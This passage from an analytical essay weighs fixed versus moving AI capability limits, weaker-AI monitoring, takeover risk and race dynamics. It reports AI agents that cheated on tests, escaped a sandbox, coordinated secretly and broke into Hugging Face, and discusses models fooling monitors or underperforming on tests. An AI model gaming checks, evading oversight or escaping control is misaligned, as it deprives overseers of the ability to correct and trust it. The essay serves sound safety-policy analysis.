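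A moving limit could still work as a ceiling below AGI for a while. If companies adopted Pachocki's proposal, set the first limit at today's frontier, and then failed for ten years to find a better way to monitor AI, the limit would stay there the whole time. The two approaches would then differ mainly in where the first limit lies.

### The case for letting the limit move

Developers argue that a permanent ceiling gives up benefits even after the danger has gone. Adding safeguards to the earlier bet, with its probability *p* of having crossed the threshold, gain *G* and loss *L*, shows what they mean. Let *s* be the probability that the safeguards hold even if the model has crossed. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if

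*p* × (1 − *s*) < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the loss is 999 times the gain, developers without safeguards must stop once *p* reaches 0.1%, but developers whose safeguards hold 98% of the time can continue until *p* reaches 5%. A fixed ceiling set at 0.1% ignores *s*, the chance that safeguards hold, so it would stop developers there even if their safeguards were good enough to allow 5%.

Moving limits also reward safety work. Suppose there are two ways to train a model to the same level of ability, and one is much easier to monitor but takes ten times as much computing. A cap on computing would favour the method that is harder to monitor, while a limit based on risk would favour the safer one, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out. The research group thinks a risk-based limit would be ideal if governments implemented it well, partly because stronger AI could help with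 safety research once it was safe to build. But the group is concerned that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the system easier for an incompetent or malicious government to spoil.

A third argument, from Karnofsky (2024) in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, is that it could take decades to understand AI risks as well as engineers understand the risks of older industries. In the meantime, companies can publish rough commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that", and correct them as they learn. Karnofsky asks critics to worry less about the lack of rigour and more about whether companies keep revising their rules and resolving the open questions.

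This is good advice for dangers that people can recover from, because a company that sets a level too high will notice and can lower it. It is much weaker advice for a threshold that might be irreversible once crossed. Revisions can also make limits less safe. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and the published frameworks often make it hard to tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

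### Who decides that a step is safe

The main objection to moving limits is that the people who judge each step gain from taking it. At OpenAI, top management can reject its safety group's advice. The company judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework does not define how much risk may remain. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and refusal is only one of several layers of protection, but nobody outside the company had agreed beforehand on what refusal rate would be enough.

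OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To do so, it must publicly admit the change, remain stricter than the rival, and find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The more careless the rival's release, the easier the last condition is to meet, because that release has already raised the overall risk. Several other companies also measure risk against their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that these companies could lower their standards together, each citing the others as justification.

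Amodei answers that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Critics agree, but they doubt that the proposed law would have much force. thezvi asks who would decide what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy alongside it, and he suspects that other companies could produce reports that meet the rules but reveal little. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

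Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked Amodei's essay but would judge Anthropic by its lobbying. The only federal bill the company had promoted was a draft from October. Common Dreams reports that it would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. That would have left no safety margin, because regulators could not have acted earlier. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law. If Anthropic supports a bill that contains his five elements, Bullock's criticism will be much weaker.

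Independent judges would remove the conflict of interest, but they would still need evidence that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think does not exist. Westover and Sheffield argue that nobody can reliably tell what a given model might do in future, so regulators who decide case by case would end up giving dangerous projects a "stamp of approval".

The formula shows how much evidence a judge would need. If *p* is 5%, the safeguards have to hold 98% of the time, and about 150 independent trials without a failure would make a judge 95% confident of that. If *p* is 50%, the safeguards have to hold 99.8% of the time, which takes about 1,500 trials. Companies can easily run that many. But the calculation is valid only if the trials are a fair sample of what the safeguards will face, and before the next model exists, every trial uses a weaker one. Once it exists, developers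 can test it directly, but by then they have already taken the step that the judge was supposed to approve. Isolating the new model during testing would be reasonable if they were sure they could contain it, but the model that broke into Hugging Face was also being tested at the time.

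## Whether controls can hold once systems outsmart their overseers

Tests of controls on today's models are weak evidence about the next model if that model can work out what its overseers check and act where they don't look. This possibility is the main reason for the premise that nobody can rely on safeguards above the threshold. It is also a problem for the principle of keeping capabilities below it, because the people enforcing a capability limit would be working with systems just under that limit, which may already be good at misleading them.

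### Why overseers might lose

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control of an AI system, which works before or during an operation, from oversight, which includes reviewing the operation afterwards. A later review cannot undo an irreversible step, so people would need control above the AGI threshold.

A more capable system might escape control because it sees more options than its overseers, who can only block the routes they have thought of. Nobody can give an example of a route that no human could imagine, so this part of the argument relies on an analogy with chess, where a beginner cannot list all of a grandmaster's traps in advance.

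A system might also act too fast for its overseers to respond. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to check a serious alarm, and in that time a system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person can do 50 hours' worth of human thinking.

Overseers might be unable to judge what they see. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for humans to follow, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. People would then need AI to check AI. If reviewers cannot tell a good plan from one that only looks good, their approval is very weak evidence that a plan is good.

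*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power from people instead of granting it to them. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in his newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025), thinks it touches on some of the hardest parts of AI safety. Aguirre separates control from alignment. An aligned system has the same goals as people, while a controlled system is one that people can direct and stop whatever its goals are. He gives the analogy of a slow chief executive who can't follow the staff's work and so can only approve it, even if the staff are perfectly loyal. Alignment might make the results good, but people would no longer be deciding them.

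Christiano devoted the first of his three Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, to why a stronger system would oppose the people who built it. His answer starts with training, which rewards models for high scores and so produces models that pursue them. Some models cheat, and when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. On a hard enough task, the surest way to get a high score is to take over the grading. A system that had done so would have a reason to stop people from taking back control of the grading.

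Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. He would put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. By November he thought the one-year risk was closer to 10% than to 1%.

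Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats the fear of a disaster within months as an outlier even among AI safety researchers, most of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. The step from cheating on a test to overpowering governments is the most open to doubt. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, shares much of the alarm but lists several ways the outcome could be better. The system might get its reward and not care about anything further, it might judge the risks too great, or people might notice in time to reverse what had happened.

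### Supervision by weaker AIs

Less capable people routinely supervise more capable ones. Hospital boards oversee surgeons, and auditors catch fraud by clever accountants. The overseers of an AI system also have powers that no employer has over staff. They can run the same model thousands of times in invented situations, read its written reasoning, inspect its internal activity and decide what it can access. Checking work is also often easier than doing it. For example, a simple program can verify a mathematical proof that neither the program nor its owner could have found.

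The most developed version of this reply uses weaker AI systems as guards:

1. Developers choose a model too weak to carry out a harmful plan of its own, so that they can trust it.
2. This model reads everything the stronger one does and gives each action a score for suspicion.
3. People examine the most suspicious actions and block the harmful ones.
4. Once they understand the stronger model well enough to trust it, it can help to supervise the next.

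Even a poor monitor can be useful if a harmful plan takes many steps. If it catches each bad action with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all *n* bad actions is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With *d* at 11%, slightly above the rate at which OpenAI's monitor caught GPT-6 Astra's hidden errors, it would miss a single bad action 89% of the time but miss 50 in a row only 0.3% of the time.

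The assumption that the monitor catches each action independently is weak, because a system that knows which actions the monitor misses can take only those. Taking 50 of them is then no riskier for it than taking one. GPT-6 Astra may have been doing something like this on OpenAI's programming test, where the monitor caught nothing. The fourth step has a similar weakness, because each generation of supervisors depends on the last. If every handover has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row all go well is only about 60%.

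Weaker AIs may well be enough to supervise systems slightly stronger than themselves, especially where harm takes many visible steps. The case for relying on them is much weaker when the gap in ability is wide or the harm takes only one step. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial". The Alignment Research Center, which he runs, is working on a backup in case current methods fail. BetaKit reports that he puts the backup's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

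*Control Inversion* grants that there may in theory be another way to control superintelligence. Developers would build it from formally verified systems, which come with a mathematical proof that they meet their specification, and would expand its abilities gradually and with extreme care. Today's frontier models are instead trained networks, and there is no complete specification of good behaviour to verify them against.

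### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested some of these ideas in practice. OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, some of which were impossible to solve honestly. They got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat.

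METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents had coordinated for days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Nobody had told them to cooperate, but they divided up the work, and some deliberately accepted failure on their own task to help the group.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* notes that by then Hugging Face had already issued its own alert about a breach. There were earlier warning signs. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short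 leash* says the agents had been getting into other systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing.

This is strong evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own systems, even ones that are not superintelligent. It is weaker evidence that good controls would fail, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards so that the tests would reveal the models' full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the models did not defeat those controls, because they were not in place. This is somewhat reassuring about the technology but hardly about OpenAI, since a developer most needs to notice an escape when it is testing dangerous abilities. The case was also not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause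 investigations* reports that in May METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from several large developers acted against their users' intentions.

Observers disagree about how much the incident reveals about a possible takeover. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, felt that it went more than halfway to one. Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, but without two important escalations: they did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that such tools can do terrible damage. Volition may not matter much for control, since OpenAI would have had the same trouble stopping agents that were mechanically maximising a test score. But the missing escalations do matter,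 because the agents were pursuing test answers and people were able to stop them once they noticed.

The investigation that followed the hacking is the best available evidence on how well AI supervises AI, and it is discouraging. METR's three-person team could not read all the records by hand in the time available, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Mother Jones reports that the investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

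The records were too long for people to read, and the AI that could read them was easily persuaded. Stronger agents would presumably produce longer records and more persuasive reasoning. A defender of the weaker-AI approach can fairly object that the inquiry was hurried and that nobody had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol because they trusted it. OpenAI also restricted the investigators to a single week of the incident and a few days in its offices. But the approach has to work under such conditions.

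### Safe mainly because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explained why the company believed its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It argued that the models probably could not do much in secret and probably had no severe hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would probably catch some of the remaining harm.

METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They concluded from examples Anthropic left out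 of the public version that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A simple model shows why the reason a risk is low matters as much as how low it is. In this model, a catastrophe happens only if the AI is misaligned, it is capable enough to cause the harm, and the safeguards fail. The risk is the product of these three probabilities, which are invented for the example.

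| | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July's models | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| A stronger model | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |

The risk grows 50-fold even though neither alignment nor safeguards have got worse. In practice, both might also get worse as ability grows, because a more capable model is better at hiding its goals and getting around monitors. Anthropic acknowledges part of this by listing among its report's limitations the possibility that the relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

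METR's judgement therefore supports a ceiling fairly directly, because a capability limit would hold fixed the factor the reviewers relied on most. The judgement does not prove that stronger models will be dangerous, since safeguards and alignment could improve in the meantime, and finding the evidence inadequate is different from finding misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues also describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it did neither.

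### A limit has no stronger system to contain

Under a capability limit, nobody builds a system above the threshold, so overseers don't need to predict what one would try. They only have to manage systems that existing methods can handle, and the margin gives them some protection if those methods are worse than they think.

A second advantage of stopping before building a very powerful model is that there is no trained model to steal, although techniques can still leak. Christiano worries about a company that builds such a model, finds it unsafe and holds it back. In the interview that thezvi discusses, he says there is a good chance that someone would steal the model or the techniques behind it. Waiting would then be very risky for the company, because it would be racing against whoever had the copy. Stopping after building the model may therefore be less stable than stopping before.

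But people still have to know when models have reached the limit, and the argument about outsmarted overseers casts doubt on whether they can. The permitted models closest to the limit are also the ones best able to deceive. If they recognise tests and underperform on them, a regulator could approve a model that is over the limit. A limit based on tests therefore has to be set below the level at which models can reliably fool the tests, which may be well below the level at which they could defeat their overseers. GPT-6 Astra's results on hidden errors make it doubtful that today's most capable models are still below such a limit.

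Anthropic may have passed its own early warning threshold for automated AI research without knowing it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR could not settle the matter even with extensive private data. Its review came out on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. In that time the frontier gains more than 4 points on the Epoch index at the usual pace, and nearly 9 at twice that pace.

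METR estimates that Anthropic's AI development has sped up, mostly because of help from AI. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the company appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, and that METR confidently rules out growth in training compute as the cause. However, Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. Mother Jones adds that outsiders cannot check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

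Systems below the capability limit help discover better training methods, so the next model may jump well past the limit even if every earlier model was safely under it. Christiano points to mathematics, where he thinks AI made more progress in October than people had in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He said in his second lecture that machine learning is a similar kind of work, although BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) notes that he also called it messier and more dependent on computing power. According to Infobae, he now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier.

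Groups of agents cause a different problem. In the July incident, the agents found a way to communicate and organised themselves, so testing only teams designed by people would not have measured what 1,200 of them could do. An action level has to allow for this, either by adding points to the margin or by capping how many copies may run at once.

A cap on computing power avoids some of these difficulties because inspectors can enforce it by counting chips, and a model cannot change that count by doing badly on tests. This is probably the strongest reason to base the limit on computing power, although it is a crude measure and better algorithms would still weaken the limit by getting more capability from the same chips.

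### The doomed climber

A limit that can fail may be worse than no limit. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make this argument about safety measures in general. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. It is kinder to refuse her the chalk, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones and a fall from higher up would kill her.

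The argument about AI has the same form:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur. As one possible definition, Cappelen and colleagues suggest an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
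4. **Common decency.** If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures. This sounds absurd, and Cappelen and colleagues present it as a puzzle. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

The third premise is more plausible than it first looks. Christiano's best-known invention, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's judgements of their answers. It was meant to make models behave as people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Nielsen (2025) argues more generally in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. The response to the July break-in, which did limited damage and killed nobody, also fits the pattern. OpenAI improved its monitoring, judged its safeguards sufficient, and released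 a stronger model within weeks.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. *Optimists* deny the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. *Mitigators* accept that failures will happen but deny the second premise, arguing that people can limit the damage. *Holists* think it is a mistake to look only at the first failure, because people might learn from it or the benefits of AI might outweigh it.

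Against all three, they argue that safety can never be perfectly reliable because it depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also requires precision and harm does not, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is much harder than damaging the wall around it. Even if safety and danger stayed level on average, random swings would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later that happened, the more powerful the system would be. They also reply to the holists who hope to learn from failure that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb.

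The weakest premise is that failure is certain. Failure becomes certain in the long run only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. At a constant 10% a year, the chance of a failure within ten years is 65%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of a failure ever happening is only about 19%. The three objections are reasons to doubt that the risk would fall this fast while AI keeps getting stronger, but they don't show that it can't.

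Safety measures can do more harm than good even if they have some chance of preventing failure altogether. Suppose that without them a failure comes early and does 10 units of harm, and that with them any failure comes late and does 1,000. The measures are then worth having only if their chance of preventing failure is above 99%. If the late failure did only 20 units of harm, a chance above 50% would be enough. Safety measures are therefore hardest to defend when they let developers continue towards a system whose failure would be far worse, which is the situation the margin is supposed to avoid.

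### A firm ceiling and a leaky one

In their conclusion, Cappelen and colleagues mention but do not explore the reply that people might choose not to develop such powerful AI. They also list bans on some research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support.

The argument that safety measures make the eventual failure worse, by postponing it until AI is more powerful, does not apply if AI capabilities have a firm ceiling. Chalk is harmful because it lets the climber go higher before she falls, and a ceiling limits how high she can go. Safety measures might still postpone the first failure until AI reaches the ceiling, but AI could not become more powerful than that. If the ceiling is low enough that people can recover from a failure there, making failures rarer is simply good. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to maintenance checklists for aircraft or sterile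 surgical instruments, because these do not obviously make the next accident worse, and the same would be true of AI safeguards under a firm ceiling.

A ceiling that lets some progress through may not avoid this problem. If algorithms supply about 40% of AI progress, as the earlier figures for compute caps suggest, they would still add about 5.6 points a year to the Epoch index under a compute cap. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first serious failure comes after two years of unrestricted growth from today's 174 points, and that a ceiling at 174 lasts ten years and then collapses.

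| Rule | Score at the first serious failure |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | 202, in two years |
| Firm ceiling | No higher than 174 |
| Ceiling collapses, research continued throughout | 230 or more, in ten years or later |
| Ceiling collapses, research stopped as well | 202, in twelve years |

In the third row, researchers accumulated ten years of better methods while the ceiling held, and developers could use them all at once when it collapsed. The first failure then came from a system at least 28 points stronger than the one that would have failed without any ceiling. In the last row, no better methods accumulated, so the ceiling gained people ten years without making the first system to fail any stronger. This is another reason to take seriously the restriction on research that Scher and colleagues propose.

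The comparison still undervalues the leaky ceiling because it counts only how powerful AI is when the ceiling fails. It leaves out the value of ten more years to the people who live through them. Safety research might also gain more from the delay than capabilities research does, and a 230-point system that people understand could be less dangerous than a 202-point system that they don't. Cappelen and colleagues would answer that learning also depends on slow and fallible institutions. Neither side has much evidence about which kind of research would gain more.

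The danger also depends on how a capability ceiling fails. If inspectors catch a developer slightly over the limit, they can tighten the rule while capabilities are still low. But if models mislead the tests, or a government that never accepted the ceiling trains in secret, the ceiling can appear to hold, and the first sign of failure might be a system that its overseers cannot stop.

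## What the principle costs and whether rivals would keep to it

Even a ceiling on AI capabilities that held perfectly would lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that more capable AI might help to cure, and a cure delayed by ten years would come too late for those who died in the meantime. Their deaths are as irreversible as a loss of control. So anyone who wants to stop below AGI has to show that crossing the threshold would be far worse than these losses, and that other countries would stop too.

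### The lives lost by waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if it is left untreated. Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, does not assume here that they are small.

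His simplest model counts only the remaining years of people now alive. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

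The 97% limit depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Under most of his assumptions, people should launch at once if the risk is low and wait a few years if it is high. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger is soon gone, and very slow progress usually does too, because waiting achieves little. Discounting the distant future at 3% a year lengthens the waits somewhat, since centuries of extra life then count for less.

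He also argues that developers should often move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because researchers learn fastest from the real system. This is nearly the opposite of the safe-margin principle. It makes sense if an AGI is harmless until someone deploys it, as his model assumes. But OpenAI's agents broke out in July while the company was still testing them. If an AGI could do the same, or if someone could steal it, a pause before deployment would come too late.

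### Counting future generations

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out people who are not yet born. In a note to the online version, he says an analysis including them "might never get done" and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Carlsmith thinks that ignoring future people here would be a glaring moral omission. He applies the same kind of trade-off to civilisation as a whole, which he thinks faces a background risk of roughly 0.1% a year from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats that safe superintelligence might reduce. For individuals, he uses an annual risk of death of 0.75%, because about 60 million of 8 billion people die each year, whereas Bostrom's assumption of 40 remaining years of life implies 2.5%.

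A simplified version of both models shows how much this matters. Let *m* be the yearly background risk that AGI would remove, *P* the current risk that AGI itself ends in catastrophe, and *r* the share of *P* that safety research removes each year. Another year's wait is worthwhile roughly as long as

*r* × *P* > *m* × (1 − *P*).

Suppose *P* starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of whatever remains each year.

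| What people want to protect | Background risk a year | Acceptable risk from AGI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Existing people, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 7% | 19 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1% | 37 years |

The longest wait is doubtful because safety research would have to keep up the same pace for decades. The acceptable risk is more informative. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should accept only about a twentieth of the risk acceptable to someone who counts only the people alive today. If the world became more dangerous, say because AI made biological weapons easier to produce, the acceptable risk would rise again, to about 9% at a background risk of 1% a year.

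The people who decide when to deploy AGI may not share humanity's interests. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. An executive who hopes to live for 1,400 years, for example, has a personal reason to deploy AGI sooner.

Bostrom's best reply is that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain, so giving them priority favours an earlier launch. This should trouble healthy people in rich countries who want to wait. But he assumes that the new medicine reaches everyone, and sets aside most questions about who would benefit. If the benefits went mainly to the owners of AI companies, the poor would bear the same risk for a much smaller gain.

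People also show little sign of wanting to live by such a model. Carlsmith observes that if they did, everyone would be obsessively trying to survive until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone is. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who at 58 has less time to wait than younger people, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### What AI could still do below the limit

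How much we would lose by capping AI capabilities depends on how much of AI's benefit systems below the cap could deliver. Keep The Future Human argues that the world needs better tools for its biologists and physicists more than it needs a data centre full of "digital geniuses". Narrow systems are already superhuman at some tasks, such as playing particular games. Developers could also combine several limited systems with ordinary software, so that people can follow what each part does.

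Existing models also have plenty of unused potential. Rodriguez (2026) points out that if governments stopped companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today, and businesses and researchers would keep finding new uses for them.

Bostrom doubts that AI just below AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most patients. He is probably right, but this weakens his own case as well. Where trials are already at capacity, better ideas from a more capable AI add little, unless AGI can also shorten the trials.

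A medical breakthrough without AGI would make waiting for AGI much less harmful. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Spending heavily on narrow medical AI is therefore a good way to reduce the harm a capability ceiling would do by delaying AGI, and it would save lives even if the ceiling failed.

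So the fifth premise holds fairly well for anyone who cares substantially about future generations, or who thinks that AI below the limit could supply most of the medical advances. It is weakest for someone who cares only about people alive now and expects AGI to end ageing.

### The race as a game

People often describe the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if they stopped. Carlsmith argues that cooperation may be easier than that. In his example, a country that rushes to superintelligence alone runs a 50% risk of human extinction. If its rival gets there first, the risk is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%.

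Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, and a shared world at 70. If both race, each wins half the time. Given these risks, the country's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Race | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | ½ × 50 + ½ × 16 = 33 |

A country does better to stop if its rival stops, because racing alone adds too much risk of extinction, but better to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It is stable for both countries to stop or for both to race, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to stop.

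Now suppose both governments think the risk is lower, 30% for their own project and 40% for the rival's. Racing alone is worth 70, which beats the 63 from stopping together. If the rival races, racing is worth 47 and stopping only 24. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop is worthless unless someone can verify it. If inspectors catch a cheating country early enough for the other to start racing too, the cheating country gets 47 instead of 70. Cheating is then worse than stopping together once the chance of being caught that early is above about 30%, so inspections don't have to be very reliable.

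A government that sees no danger values racing alone at 100 and racing together at 70, the same as stopping together. It gains nothing from an agreement, and it has a reason to cheat unless inspections are certain to catch it. Better inspections can't fix this, so persuading such a government that the danger is real may do more for stability than any verification technology.

### What inspectors could and could not confirm

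Counting chips would probably meet the 30% standard for large training runs. Secret research on algorithms is much harder to find. Carlsmith compares this problem to enforcing the convention against biological weapons, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for years while the convention was in force. He still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world.

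An agreement also needs a plan in case a country expels inspectors. Carlsmith suggests that governments might put approved data centres where others could attack them if cooperation broke down. That would make cheating less attractive, but it would also give nuclear powers a new reason to strike each other.

A fixed ceiling is easier to verify than rising limits in one respect, because it requires sharing far less information about the models. Before an international body can approve a more capable American model, it has to study how the model works, and the United States would assume that anything a Chinese staff member saw would soon reach Beijing. Such leaks would speed up the secret projects the body was supposed to prevent. Carlsmith nevertheless expects countries to be less willing to adopt a ceiling with no plan for moving past it, and he is probably right about that too.

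Companies face the same problem, since none wants to slow down first and lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez adds that automated research makes this worse. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but if a competitor's AI can do all of the research, the company might fall several months behind. Within one country, though, a government can make all the companies stop at once, which is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones.

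### How governments reacted in autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

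Leaders of rival companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, supported him, but President Donald Trump did not. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI, wins", called the industry's fears "a hoax", and said that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. In terms of the game, he sees a large prize for winning and almost no risk in racing, the beliefs that make an agreement hardest to reach.

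His position on rules has been less consistent. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*, he acknowledged in September that the authorities "can put guardrails" on new technologies. On 29 September he presented a White House accord on "super intelligence", which six technology executives signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* says the accord asks companies for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

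Hindustan Times adds that Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, though he still supported rapid development. Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reports that he had accepted that some regulation was needed, but describes his approach as beating China first and dealing with the risks afterwards. These positions do not amount to support for a ceiling on AI capabilities.

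The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by China's Communist Party, responded to Amodei by accusing him of trying to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto. Some of this is propaganda, but the complaint has a basis, because Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China. Mejor Informado reports that President Xi Jinping told a BRICS summit he wanted more cooperation, open-source AI and a global pact on AI governance. A pact might help to enforce a ceiling on AI capabilities, but open-source models would make that harder because nobody can recall them. The US and Chinese governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

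Amodei opposes a halt, and in November he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The Indian Express reports that he also thinks a global pause is unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify. He wants the United States to widen its lead over China during the next three to five years to create more room to negotiate limits. The two countries could start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

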